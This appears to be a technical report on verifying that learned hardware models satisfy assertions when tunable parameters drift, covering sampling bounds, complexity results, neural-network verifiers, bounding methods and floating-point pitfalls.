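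Distance from p* can also be the wrong measure of what an attacker can do. Suppose a regulator stores its voltage as an 8-bit code in steps of 5 millivolts, and the attacker can flip a single bit. Flipping the lowest bit changes the voltage by 5 millivolts, while flipping the highest changes it by 640. An interval wide enough to contain the larger change includes more than a hundred codes that one flip cannot produce. The exact region contains only the chosen code and its eight one-bit variants, which the engineer can list as alternatives. If noise can add to the attack, the region must also include an interval around each of those nine voltages, with the radius used for noise.

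Assumptions about the inputs need the same scrutiny. The assumption that jitter stays below 5% of the clock period may hold on an undisturbed board, but an attacker who can feed in a clock signal could exceed that limit. In that case, the assumption should state the limit that the hardware enforces.

For this check, an attacker who sees the input before changing the knobs is no more dangerous than one who has to change them in advance, because the formula begins "for all p' and x" and swapping the two doesn't affect its truth. In the manual, Brauße and colleagues give the solver a single query that searches for a violating p' and x together. A passing check means that no such pair exists, which rules out both attackers. If a pair does exist, the informed attacker can wait for x and then set p', while the attacker who moves first sets p' and succeeds only if x then occurs.

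Diehl describes robust optimization as a game in which the designer moves first and an adverse player, nature, then picks the disturbance. If the device can also adjust itself, it matters whether it does so before or after the disturbance. Suppose an attacker shifts a knob by d and the device adds a correction u, both between −1 and 1. The assertion requires |d + u| ≤ 0.1. If the device measures d first, it sets u = −d and the assertion holds. If u is fixed beforehand, the attacker can always make |d + u| at least 1. The formula for a device that retunes itself is "for every d there is a u such that, for all x, the assertion holds". Swapping "for every d" and "there is a u" would instead describe a device that fixes u beforehand.

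The stability check does not model correction. A pass remains valid for a self-tuning device that can leave its knobs unchanged, but the device may have been able to correct a failure that the check reports. A check that fixes every knob in advance likewise ignores an engineer's ability, during design, to measure one component before choosing the next. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* gives the example of buying an actuator after testing the sensor that was delivered.

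### Probabilistic alternatives

If the disturbance is noise and the engineer does have data on it, a requirement on probability may match the actual need better than a requirement on every p'. A chance constraint is such a requirement. It has the form

P(for all permitted x, the assertion holds at p') ≥ 1 − ε,

where P is the probability over manufactured devices and ε is the fraction of failures the engineer will accept. A pass over a box that holds a fraction 1 − ε of the devices implies the chance constraint. The converse fails, because a design can meet the constraint comfortably while one remote corner of the box contains a counterexample.

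The design literature uses several names for these approaches. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) contrasts methods that optimise the worst value over all perturbations with reliability-based methods, which constrain the probability of failure. It says that worst-case methods generally have to use linearisation, which assumes small perturbations. SMLP avoids that approximation because the learned model is an explicit formula that a solver can analyse directly. *Reliability-Based Robust Design Optimization Method for Engineering Systems with Uncertainty Quantification* (2022) distinguishes reliability-based design from "robust design optimization" in a narrower sense, which mainly seeks a good design whose performance varies little.

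Some methods maximise the mean performance over the region. This is reasonable when a poor device is only slightly worse than a good one, but a high mean does not show that an assertion holds throughout the region. For example, one design might have an operating margin of 4 dB on every board, while another has 6 dB on nine boards out of ten and 1 dB on the tenth. The second has the higher mean, 5.5 dB against 4 dB, but a tenth of its boards fail the 3 dB requirement, so only the first design passes the worst-case check.

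The simplest way to test a chance constraint is to sample. Draw N configurations at random from the distribution of manufactured devices and test each one. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

q ≈ 3/N.

If 3,000 samples produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. This bound does not depend on the number of knobs. For the 44-knob board, a proof over the 3σ box guarantees that at least 88.8% of devices pass, while 3,000 samples without a failure support a pass rate of at least about 99.9% at the same 95% confidence. For ordinary manufacturing noise with a well-measured distribution, sampling can therefore support a stronger claim about yield than the proof does, with modest computation.

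Sampling still does not give a proof, and the bound holds only for the distribution the samples came from, so a change of supplier can invalidate it. Distributionally robust methods reduce that dependence by guarding against the worst distribution in a set, but someone still has to justify the choice of set. Even 3,000 samples without a failure are no evidence of safety against an attacker, because an attacker does not draw at random.

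Sampling can also mislead when the device has inputs. Suppose every board fails on one input in a million. An engineer who draws 3,000 random pairs (p', x) will see no failure with probability 99.7%, and will then report a failure rate below 0.1% even though no board meets the assertion. The bound is correct for pairs, but the requirement is about boards. To bound the failure rate of boards, the engineer has to draw only p' at random and run ordinary verification on each draw, using a solver to cover all the inputs.

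The worst-case approach also limits performance. Brauße and colleagues note that the larger the stability region, the further the guaranteed result may fall from the best value at a single point. A designer who insists on 4σ in 44 knobs may have to accept a slower link to protect against boards that the factory will never make. For a cheap product that the factory tests before shipping, scrapping one board in a thousand is probably the better choice, but it is a poor choice if nobody would notice the failure in service or if someone might cause it on purpose.

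The two methods can also be combined. Once a proof covers the 3σ box of the 44-knob board, failures can occur only among the 11.2% of boards outside it. The engineer can then draw all 3,000 samples from those boards and verify each one for every permitted input. If none fails, the failure rate outside the box is at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence, and the rate over all boards is at most 0.112 × 0.1%, or roughly one in 9,000. Without the proof, 3,000 samples with no failures would only show that the rate over all boards is at most about one in 1,000.

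## How the check differs from ordinary verification

For a chosen configuration p*, ordinary verification means proving

for all x and y: if M(p*, x) = y and α(p*, x), then assert(p*, x, y).

Verification with stability means proving

for all p', x and y: if θ(p*, p') and M(p', x) = y and α(p', x), then assert(p', x, y).

The check replaces the constant p* in the model, the assumptions and the assertion with a variable p', which ranges over the stability region. The change to the assumptions α matters when one of them ties an input to a knob. Suppose a device stores a speed limit as a knob, and the engineer assumes that the clock never exceeds it. If the limit drifts upward, the check must also cover faster clocks.

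### When one check implies the other

A pass with stability implies an ordinary pass because the region always contains p*. The converse is false, since p* = 0 in the piecewise example passes only the ordinary check. The two checks coincide if θ is equality or the radius is 0.

Each run of ordinary verification covers only one configuration p', so an assertion verified at several configurations in the region may still fail at others there.

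Ordinary verification of a single configuration is enough to check a whole box of them if raising a knob never lowers the model's output for any input, the assertion has the form y ≥ T, and the assumptions are plain ranges. The worst configuration in the box is then the one with every knob at its lowest permitted value, so only that one needs to be verified. Someone must first prove that the model is monotone in this sense, which for ReLU networks is as hard in the worst case as verification itself, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026). But a monotonicity proof over the full range of the knobs can be reused for every configuration the designer might later consider.

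### Knobs as variables

With the knobs fixed, a tool can simplify the model before the proof starts. A unit in the first layer of a ReLU network might compute the sum

s = 10p − 20x − 1.9,

where p is the trace width in millimetres and x is the jitter as a fraction of the clock period, between 0 and 0.05. At p = 0.30 the knob's term is the number 3, which leaves s = 1.1 − 20x. This lies between 0.1 and 1.1, so the unit always copies its sum and behaves as a linear function. If the width can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.32, s ranges from −0.1 to 1.3, and the proof also has to consider the case in which the unit outputs zero.

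Decision trees behave similarly. If the width is fixed at 0.30 millimetres, the comparison "wider than 0.35 millimetres" is false, so a tool can delete the branch for wider values. With a radius of 0.02 the comparison is still false throughout the region, but with a radius of 0.06 both branches are possible.

For polynomial models, letting the parameters vary can turn a linear problem into a nonlinear one. If the model contains the product p·x and p is fixed at 3, the term is 3x, which is linear. When a varying p' replaces p, the term becomes p'·x, a product of two unknowns, which a solver restricted to linear arithmetic can't handle.

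### Reading a failure

In an example from the manual by Brauße and colleagues, the chosen configuration is p₁ = 7, p₂ = 6 and the assertion is y₁ ≥ −10. SMLP reports a failure at p₁ = 7.5, p₂ = 6.125 and x = 1, where the model predicts y₁ ≈ −58.4.

Such a failure can mean either that the assertion already fails at p* or that it holds there and fails only nearby. The counterexample alone isn't enough to tell which. In the same run, SMLP returns the same counterexample for the assertion y₁ > 20, which no permitted input satisfies at the chosen configuration.

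SMLP separately reports whether at least one permitted input satisfies the assertion at the chosen configuration p*. The answer is yes for y₁ ≥ −10 and no for y₁ > 20. A "no" shows that the failure comes from p* itself, but a "yes" is much weaker than an ordinary pass, which requires the assertion to hold for every permitted input.

If the check fails, running it again with r = 0 shows whether the failure depends on drift. If the second run also fails, the design violates the assertion even without drift, at least according to the model, and tighter manufacturing won't help. If it passes, the engineer can tighten the tolerance, move p* away from the failure, or reconsider whether the assertion is stricter than the device needs.

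The engineer can also run a quick test without a solver by evaluating the model at p* on the counterexample's input, if that input is permitted at p*. If the assertion fails, the fault is already present at p*. If it holds, the engineer still needs the run at r = 0, because another input may fail at p*.

### One query for a fixed configuration

To prove either formula, the solver searches for a counterexample, which for the stability check is a solution of

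there exist p', x and y such that θ(p*, p') and M(p', x) = y and α(p', x) and not assert(p', x, y).

The check has no remaining "for all" quantifiers, provided that θ, α and the assertion contain none. It has more unknowns than ordinary verification because p' is also unknown, but it still needs only one satisfiability query.

Wurm makes this comparison precise for ReLU networks. Each unit contributes a small formula made of linear equations and inequalities, so the formula for the whole network grows in proportion to the network's size. A theorem that Eduardo Sontag published in 1985 shows that the difficulty of deciding a statement built from such formulas depends on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate. If the statement has only a single block of "for all", the problem is in co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.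 For a ReLU network, the proof is a list of which units copy their sums and which output zero at some counterexample. Linear programming can then recover the counterexample from this list.

Ordinary verification of a ReLU network against linear conditions is co-NP-complete. König describes verification as NP-complete, but he is referring to the complementary problem of searching for a violation. The stability check adds p' to the existing block of universally quantified variables, which creates no new quantifier alternation. If the region is a box and the assumptions and assertion are linear, the check therefore stays in co-NP. It is also co-NP-complete, because ordinary verification is the case r = 0. Even so, the stability check can take much longer than ordinary verification on a particular network.

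### Choosing the configuration is a different problem

A designer who wants the solver to find p* has to prove a longer statement:

there exists p such that η(p) holds and, for all p', x and y: if θ(p, p') and M(p', x) = y and α(p', x), then assert(p', x, y).

Negating the condition gives "for every p, there exist …", which still has both quantifiers, so a single quantifier-free query is no longer enough. This report describes the search methods that handle this later, along with the use of SMLP on hardware designs.

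A result about backdoors shows how much harder the problem can be. A backdoored image classifier assigns a label chosen by the attacker to any image that carries a certain small patch. Detecting the backdoor requires deciding whether some patch makes the network give that label to every image carrying it. Wurm proves that when the patch values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and co-NP at its first level.

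The patch corresponds to tunable parameters restricted to a grid, and the rest of the image corresponds to the inputs. Finding a grid configuration that passes even ordinary verification is therefore, in general, at least as hard as finding the patch. If a method could always find one with a number of verification runs polynomial in the problem size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

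This describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so small problems can still be easy. Three knobs with ten allowed values each give 1,000 configurations, and an engineer can check them all. For the 44-knob board, even two values per knob give far too many configurations to check.

Wurm leaves open whether the backdoor problem is equally hard when the patch can take any real value. The proof encodes true and false as 1 and 0, but a continuous patch can also equal ½, which represents neither. The result therefore does not establish how hard it is to choose tunable parameters that can take any value in an interval.

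### A query that existing verifiers accept

Brauße and colleagues treat knobs as designated inputs of the learned model. The network processes a trace width and a jitter value in the same way, since both are numbers fed to its first layer. If the stability region is a box and the assumptions are ranges, the stability check covers a single box in the network's input space.

Take a trace width of 0.30 millimetres with a radius of 0.02, jitter up to 5% of the clock period, and the assertion that the operating margin is at least 3 dB. With X₀ for the width, X₁ for the jitter and Y₀ for the predicted margin, the search for a counterexample becomes

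- 0.28 ≤ X₀ ≤ 0.32
- 0 ≤ X₁ ≤ 0.05
- Y₀ < 3.

For ordinary verification, the engineer replaces the bounds on X₀ with 0.30 ≤ X₀ ≤ 0.30 and leaves everything else unchanged. If the network was trained on rescaled data, the bounds must be rescaled in the same way.

Most neural-network verifiers already accept queries of this kind. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) identifies VNN-LIB as the de facto standard format, used in the field's competition, VNN-COMP. It is a subset of the input language of SMT solvers, limited to linear arithmetic without quantifiers. Verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which Brauße and colleagues name as tools for ordinary verification, can therefore also run the stability check on a ReLU network. In 2024 Brauße and colleagues were extending SMLP to support the network format that accompanies VNN-LIB, so that users could call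 specialised verifiers alongside SMT solvers.

Some specifications don't fit the original VNN-LIB format, such as the manual's assertion (y₂³ + p₂)/2 > 6, which contains a cube and so lies outside linear arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which proposes a successor to that format, notes that version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output (each of which may be a long list of numbers). An engineer who trained a separate network for each output would have to merge the networks first. Version 1.0 also lacks a formal definition of what a query means, so nobody can formally prove that a program translates stability specifications into the format correctly.

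If the verifier treats a whole-number knob as continuous, a pass is still valid, because the continuous range includes all the whole-number settings. But a counterexample might put the knob at 3.5, a setting the device can't have. For a categorical knob, the engineer can run one query for each category it might take.

### Related checks

Several other checks also require a condition to hold throughout a region, but they differ in what varies and what has to stay true.

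| Check | What varies | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verification | every permitted input | the assertion |
| Verification with stability | knobs near p*, and every permitted input | the assertion |
| Witness certification | knobs near p*, with one fixed input | a chosen condition |
| Local robustness | the features of one data point | the same label as at that point |
| Robustness to weight perturbation | the network's weights, and any inputs left free | a condition on the output |

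### Certifying a single witness

SMLP can also check one input value at a time. Given p* and an input x*, the user states a condition, which SMLP calls a query, and the tool checks that

for all p' and y: if θ(p*, p') and M(p', x*) = y and α(p', x*), then query(p', x*, y).

If this holds, x* is a stable witness for the query, meaning the condition remains true at x* however the knobs drift within the region. Brauße and colleagues define a stable configuration as one for which every permitted input is a stable witness to the assertion. When the inputs are continuous, certifying a finite number of them does not prove that a configuration is stable. In the piecewise example with x between −1 and 1, the input −0.5 is a stable witness to y ≤ 0 at p* = −1 for any radius up to 1, even though the assertion fails at x = 0.5.

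Witness certification can also help diagnose a failure. Suppose the stability check finds that jitter of 4% breaks the assertion on some board. The engineer can fix x* at 4% and certify the opposite condition, that the assertion fails. If the certification succeeds, the model predicts that every permitted board within tolerance fails at that jitter, so a technician should be able to reproduce the fault on any production sample. Brauße and colleagues call such an input a stable counterexample. If the certification doesn't succeed, at least one board within tolerance satisfies the assertion at that jitter, and the technician may need to look for a sample near the configuration in the counterexample.

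### Local robustness

In research on neural networks, "robustness" usually refers to small changes in the data. König gives the standard definition for a classifier f and a data point x₀, such as one image:

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x₀).

The norm is usually the Chebyshev norm, under which each pixel of an image may change by up to ε. The definition came from work on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to misclassify.

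Ordinary robustness verification of an image classifier is formally a special case of the stability check. Every pixel is a tunable parameter, the environment sets no inputs x, the chosen configuration is x₀, and the assertion is that the label equals f(x₀). The same proof methods therefore apply, but the meaning of a pass differs in two ways.

A local robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one data point, so a hundred test images need a hundred proofs. The stability check requires only the knobs to stay near p* and lets the inputs take any permitted value. One proof therefore covers a board at every permitted jitter value, including those far from any training sample.

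The required result is also relative in one case and absolute in the other. Local robustness compares the label with the network's own answer at x₀, whether or not that answer is right. If a classifier labels a board "fail" at p* and at every configuration nearby, it is locally robust there, and the board is still no good. For a numerical output, the corresponding requirement would be

|M(p', x) − M(p*, x)| ≤ t

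for some tolerance t, and a query for it needs two copies of the network. With t = 1 dB, a drop in operating margin from 6 to 4 dB would violate the requirement, although both values satisfy the assertion that the margin is at least 3 dB.

Recent tools have extended robustness checks well beyond single images. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a verifier that covers video classifiers, where the perturbation can affect every frame, and networks that operate on graphs. One of its tests comes close to the setting of the stability check. The test used networks that stand in for numerical power-flow calculations on an electrical grid, perturbed the data at the grid's nodes, and measured the share of nodes whose predicted voltages could be verified.

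### Perturbed weights

A different body of work perturbs the network's weights. If w is the list of trained weights and N(w, x) is the network's output, the requirement is

for all w' and x: if ‖w − w'‖ ≤ δ and x is in A, then N(w', x) is in B,

where A is the set of permitted inputs and B is the set of acceptable outputs. Weights can change when a chip stores them with fewer digits, when a memory fault flips a bit, or when analog hardware represents them imprecisely. In the stability check the weights stay fixed, because the learned model only describes the device and does not run on it. If a company ships the network as part of a product, it may need both checks.

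Knobs and weights also enter the arithmetic differently. In the first layer, a unit multiplies each knob by a fixed weight, so a drift of d in a knob with weight c adds c·d to the unit's sum, as a change in the constant b would. The constraints remain linear between the points where ReLU units switch. If a weight and the number it multiplies are both unknown, the sum contains a product of two unknowns, and each further layer can multiply that product by another unknown weight.

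Wurm shows that this change puts the problem in a class believed to be harder. For ReLU networks, verification over all weights in a box is as hard as proving that a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. This remains true even if the box shrinks as the network grows, so tight tolerances don't make the general problem easy. The proof relies on networks that use the same weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open the case in which each weight appears only once and varies independently.

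The check is easier when the input is fixed and only one layer's weights vary, because the numbers entering that layer are then constants. In this case, Tumlin and colleagues can compute the perturbed layer's possible outputs exactly. When several layers vary, their method computes a larger set guaranteed to contain every possible output. A proof that the property holds is still valid, but failure to prove it may only mean that the set was too large.

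The experiments used 100 images and a network with five hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, perturbing one layer at a time. In one test, each weight in a layer could move by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range. This is about the largest rounding error from 8-bit storage, which has 256 levels and so keeps each weight within half a step of its stored value. The method proved that the classification was safe for 69 of the 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. For the other 31, it could not determine whether a harmful perturbation existed. Perturbing wide layers, or several layers at once, makes the computation considerably slower.

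With weights, as with knobs, one can look for the smallest change that causes a failure instead of checking a given radius. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) starts from a bound on how fast a network's output can change with its weights and derives a formula for the smallest weight change needed to break the network's prediction.

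## How the check is carried out on a learned model

The stability check of a fixed configuration passes if the solver finds no violating p' and x. If a specification contradicts itself, no values are permitted, so every assertion passes untested, which is called a vacuous pass. SMLP's verify mode runs several smaller queries before the decisive one, mainly to rule this out.

### The steps of verify mode

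In the manual, Brauße and colleagues begin with the specification as a whole. SMLP looks for any values that satisfy it:

there exist p and x such that α(p, x) and η(p),

where η contains the limits on the designer's choice. Suppose an engineer enters jitter as a fraction in one place, x ≤ 0.05, and as a percentage in another, x ≥ 1. No x satisfies both, and this query exposes the mistake. SMLP also runs the search with the model included, adding the condition M(p, x) = y. A trained network gives an output for every input, so this query should succeed whenever the specification alone is consistent. If it doesn't, the likely cause is an error in translating the model into a formula.

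A specification can be consistent as a whole and still leave nothing to check at the chosen configuration. Suppose a device stores a speed limit p between 1 and 4 GHz, the clock speed x lies between 2 and 3 GHz, and the assumptions include x ≤ p. Many pairs satisfy this, such as p = 3 and x = 2.5. But if the designer picks p* = 1.5 with a radius of 0.2, no clock speed is permitted anywhere in the region. The decisive query would then have no solution for any assertion, however absurd, and every assertion would pass. To prevent this, SMLP fixes the knobs at p* and searches for a permitted input:

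there exist x and y such that α(p*, x) and η(p*) and M(p*, x) = y.

p* always belongs to its own region, so success here means the decisive query covers at least one real case, though not necessarily the full drift.

SMLP then tests whether the assertion is feasible at the chosen configuration:

there exist x and y such that α(p*, x) and M(p*, x) = y and assert(p*, x, y).

This step is much weaker than ordinary verification because a single input that satisfies the assertion is enough for a "yes". It also adds no protection against a vacuous pass. Once SMLP has found a permitted input at p*, the check is bound to fail if the assertion is infeasible, because every permitted input at p* is then a counterexample. The step is therefore useful only for diagnosis.

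The decisive query comes last, with the knobs free to move within the region. SMLP reports one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PASS | no permitted p' and x in the region violate the assertion |
| FAIL | the solver found a violating pair, which SMLP returns |
| ERROR | a consistency check failed, so there was nothing meaningful to verify |
| UNKNOWN | the solver stopped without settling the query |

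An UNKNOWN result can mean that the solver ran out of time or that the formula is of a kind it cannot decide. A script that runs many checks should accept a design only on PASS, because checking only for FAIL would let through designs that SMLP never verified.

### Reading the sample result

The manual's sample run ends in FAIL, with a counterexample at (7.5, 6.125) and x = 1. The first knob has moved 0.5 from its chosen value of 7.0, about 7%, and the second has moved 0.125 from 6.0, about 2%. The predicted output of −58.4 misses the threshold of −10 by 48.4, a wide margin. An engineer can confirm the failure by evaluating the model once at these values. Evaluating it again at (7.5, 6.0) with the same input shows whether the assertion still fails without the second knob's drift.

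A solver returns whatever solution it finds, which may not be the closest to p* or the most severe. The engineer therefore can't conclude that 7.4 is safe or that −58.4 is the worst output in the region.

The manual's toy specification also declares p₂ as an integer, yet the value here is 6.125. If the real knob accepts only whole numbers, the engineer should make sure the solver treats p₂ as an integer and run the check again.

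### A two-neuron network by hand

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show what the solver does. It has one knob p, one input x between 0 and 1, and the output

y = 3 − max{2p + x − 1, 0} + max{p + x − 1, 0}.

The designer chooses p* = 0.5 and requires y ≥ 1. The legal range of p contains the whole region.

Here a person can find the worst output directly. The sums inside the two units are a = 2p + x − 1 and b = p + x − 1, so a = b + p. When p is positive or zero, adding p to a number raises its ReLU by at most p, so y is never below 3 − p, a value it reaches at x = 1. When p is negative, both sums are negative and y = 3.

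With a radius of 1, the knob can drift as far as 1.5. The output is lowest there, also at 1.5, so the check passes. With a radius of 2, the knob can drift as far as 2.5, where the output is 0.5, so the check fails.

An SMT solver reaches the same answers by cases. It gives the outputs of the units their own names, u and v, and the query for a radius of 1 becomes

- a = 2p' + x − 1 and b = p' + x − 1
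- (a ≥ 0 and u = a) or (a < 0 and u = 0)
- (b ≥ 0 and v = b) or (b < 0 and v = 0)
- y = 3 − u + v
- −0.5 ≤ p' ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- y < 1.

Each "or" offers two choices, which together give four cases, all of them linear.

| Unit with sum a | Unit with sum b | Output | Why y < 1 is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies | copies | 3 − p' | it needs p' > 2, but p' is at most 1.5 |
| copies | zero | 4 − 2p' − x | it needs 2p' + x > 3, but b < 0 keeps 2p' + x below 2 |
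| zero | copies | 3 + b | y is at least 3 |
| zero | zero | 3 | y is 3 |

Every case ends in a contradiction, which proves the assertion for the whole region. Only the case in which both units copy their sums depends on the radius. At radius 2, the bound on p' in that case rises to 2.5, and the solver can return p' = 2.5 with x = 0, where y = 3 − 4 + 1.5 = 0.5.

Ordinary verification of the same network, with p fixed at 0.5, is easier. The sum a then equals x, which is never negative, so its unit always copies it. The other sum is x − 0.5, which can have either sign, so there are two cases to check. With any positive radius r, the sum a can be as low as −2r, so both units are undecided and the number of cases doubles to four.

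The network also shows that feasibility is a weak condition. If the assertion is changed to y ≥ 2.8 and p stays at 0.5, the input x = 0 gives y = 3, so the assertion is feasible. But x = 1 gives y = 2.5, so ordinary verification fails.

Twenty undecided units give about a million combinations, and 300 give roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) describes an exact method that carries a set of possible values through the network and splits it in two at each undecided unit, so the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. A good solver avoids most of this work by discarding many combinations at once. In the example, y is at least 3 whenever the unit with sum a outputs zero, so the solver doesn't have to consider the other unit in that case.

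### Trees, polynomials and smooth networks

A decision tree becomes a list of rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf. A tree with a single comparison might give

- if width ≤ 0.29, then y = 2
- if width > 0.29, then y = 4.

At a chosen width of 0.30 millimetres, the assertion y ≥ 3 passes with a radius of 0.005. With a radius of 0.02, the region includes widths at which y is below 3, and the solver can return one of them, 0.285, as a counterexample.

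For a random forest, the formula contains the rules of every tree and an equation that averages their outputs. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each needs 3,200 rules. There are 32¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but most are contradictory, because one tree's path requires a wide trace and another's a narrow one. A small region also rules out every path that lies wholly outside it.

A polynomial model is the shortest to write down, since it is a single equation such as y = 3 + 2p'x − p'², but it can be slow to check. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. However, the running time of general methods can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

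Networks with smooth activation functions are even harder for an exact solver. Antal and colleagues note that for functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, the problem of finding all reachable outputs is in most cases undecidable. An engineer who intends to verify a learned model exactly therefore has good reason to choose ReLU units before training it.

### Bounds instead of cases

One can also prove y ≥ 1 without splitting into cases, by calculating a lower bound on y. If that bound is at least 1, the assertion holds.

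Interval arithmetic is the simplest such method. It records only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. For the two-neuron network with radius r, p' lies between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r, so a lies between −2r and 1 + 2r, and b between −0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. The output u is therefore at most 1 + 2r, while v is at least 0. This gives

y ≥ 3 − (1 + 2r) + 0 = 2 − 2r.

At a radius of 1 the bound is y ≥ 0, which is too weak to prove or refute the assertion, although the true minimum is 1.5. Interval arithmetic is too pessimistic because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same knob value p'. It combines the largest u, which needs p' = 1.5 and x = 1, with v = 0, which needs p' + x ≤ 1, but no device can meet both conditions.

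A tighter method keeps a linear relation between each unit's sum and its output. If a unit's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ h(s − l)/(h − l).

These three lines enclose the graph of the ReLU function in a triangle. According to Antal and colleagues, no convex relaxation of a single unit can be tighter. At a radius of 1, the bounds on a are −2 and 3, so u is at most 0.6(a + 2). With the constraints v ≥ 0 and v ≥ b added, the lowest y over the region is 1.1, and the assertion passes without splitting.

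| Radius | Exact minimum | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | −2 |

At a radius of 1.25 the assertion is true, but the triangle bound is too low to prove it. At a radius of 2 the assertion is false. The bound is below 1 in both rows, and a low bound alone can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't provide a counterexample.

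α,β-CROWN, one of the verifiers that can run the stability check, builds on a cheaper version of the triangle. It replaces the two lower lines with a single one, z ≥ αs, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. The slope matters a great deal. For the unit with sum b, at a radius of 1, a slope of 0 leads to y ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 leads to y ≥ 1.1. The program searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains networks.

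If the best bound is still too low, the program splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a strategy called branch and bound. At the radius of 1.25, for example, it can split on the unit with sum a. If that unit copies its sum, then u = a, and since v ≥ b, y is at least 3 − a + b = 3 − p', which is at least 1.25. If the unit outputs zero, y is at least 3. This proves the assertion without splitting on the other unit. For a ReLU network, the program can in principle continue until it has fixed every undecided unit, which makes the bounds exact. Enough splitting therefore turns bounding from an incomplete method into a complete one, apart from rounding errors.

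A verifier can also split the region itself. At a radius of 1, splitting the ranges of p' and x into pieces 0.25 wide gives 32 boxes, and the verifier can then prove y ≥ 1 on each with plain interval arithmetic. This works well with two variables. For the 44-knob board, even two pieces per knob would give 2^44 boxes, which is far too many, so splitting on units works better.

### How far the solvers scale

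The field's annual competition gives the best public evidence of what these programs can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

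The benchmark closest to a small device model is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

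The same benchmark shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

Verification results are less predictable for larger networks. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far more than any exact SMT solver could handle in practice. But on a benchmark of image classifiers that are hard to verify, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 instances. The benchmark's proposer had earlier run the same program on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% did for one of the six networks. Difficulty also depends on how many units are undecided, so a small network with many undecided units can take longer to verify than a large one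 whose units are mostly fixed throughout the region.

An engineer may not match the competition's success rates on a first attempt, because participants can tune their programs to the benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as an idea for future editions. The results also give no direct comparison with exact solving, since no general SMT solver such as Z3 entered.

Stanford describes Marabou as an SMT-based tool that turns a question about a network into a constraint satisfaction problem. Its developers entered it in 11 benchmarks of VNN-COMP in 2024, but it was not entered in 2026. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) records that it performs a complete analysis on ordinary processors and divides hard queries among them. Marabou returns a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive", which can result from a timeout or a smooth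 activation function. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) used it on networks from a space application, where it always reached a conclusive answer. Those networks had a single layer of ten ReLU units, which allows at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive units.

SMLP relies on general SMT solvers because it has to handle trees, polynomials and assertions with products or powers as well as networks. Its installation instructions on PyPI include Z3 and GMP, a library for exact arithmetic on integers and fractions of any length. Until an engineer has confirmed that the installed version can also call specialised verifiers, it is safest to assume that a network has to be small enough for an exact solver. The engineer can instead write the query in VNN-LIB and run a specialised verifier separately. This has become easier because in 2026 every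 benchmark in the regular track came with a version in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which allows several networks in one query. An engineer who trained a separate model for each output may therefore no longer have to merge them.

### When rounding breaks a proof

The rounded numbers in which most fast verifiers calculate are floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can't represent odd whole numbers. Consider a network with one ReLU unit and an input x between 0 and 1:

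y = max{x + 16,777,216, 0} − 16,777,216.

The exact output is y = x. But at x = 1 the sum is 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216, so the computed output is 0. A verifier that calculates its upper bound this way gets y ≤ 0 and reports the assertion y ≤ 0.5 as proved, although the assertion is false at x = 1.

The large constant makes the example extreme. For a value near 100, a single 32-bit rounding error is at most about 0.000004, but a network performs thousands of operations and their errors can accumulate. A verifier can avoid false bounds by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, this would give y ≤ 2, which is weak but true. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Exact SMT solvers avoid the problem by calculating with fractions.

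Some tools offer both kinds of arithmetic. USI, a Swiss university, has a tool for explaining networks' decisions. According to its documentation, users can choose between OpenSMT, which solves linear constraints over the real numbers, and Marabou, which is the efficient option and "reasons over floating-point numbers".

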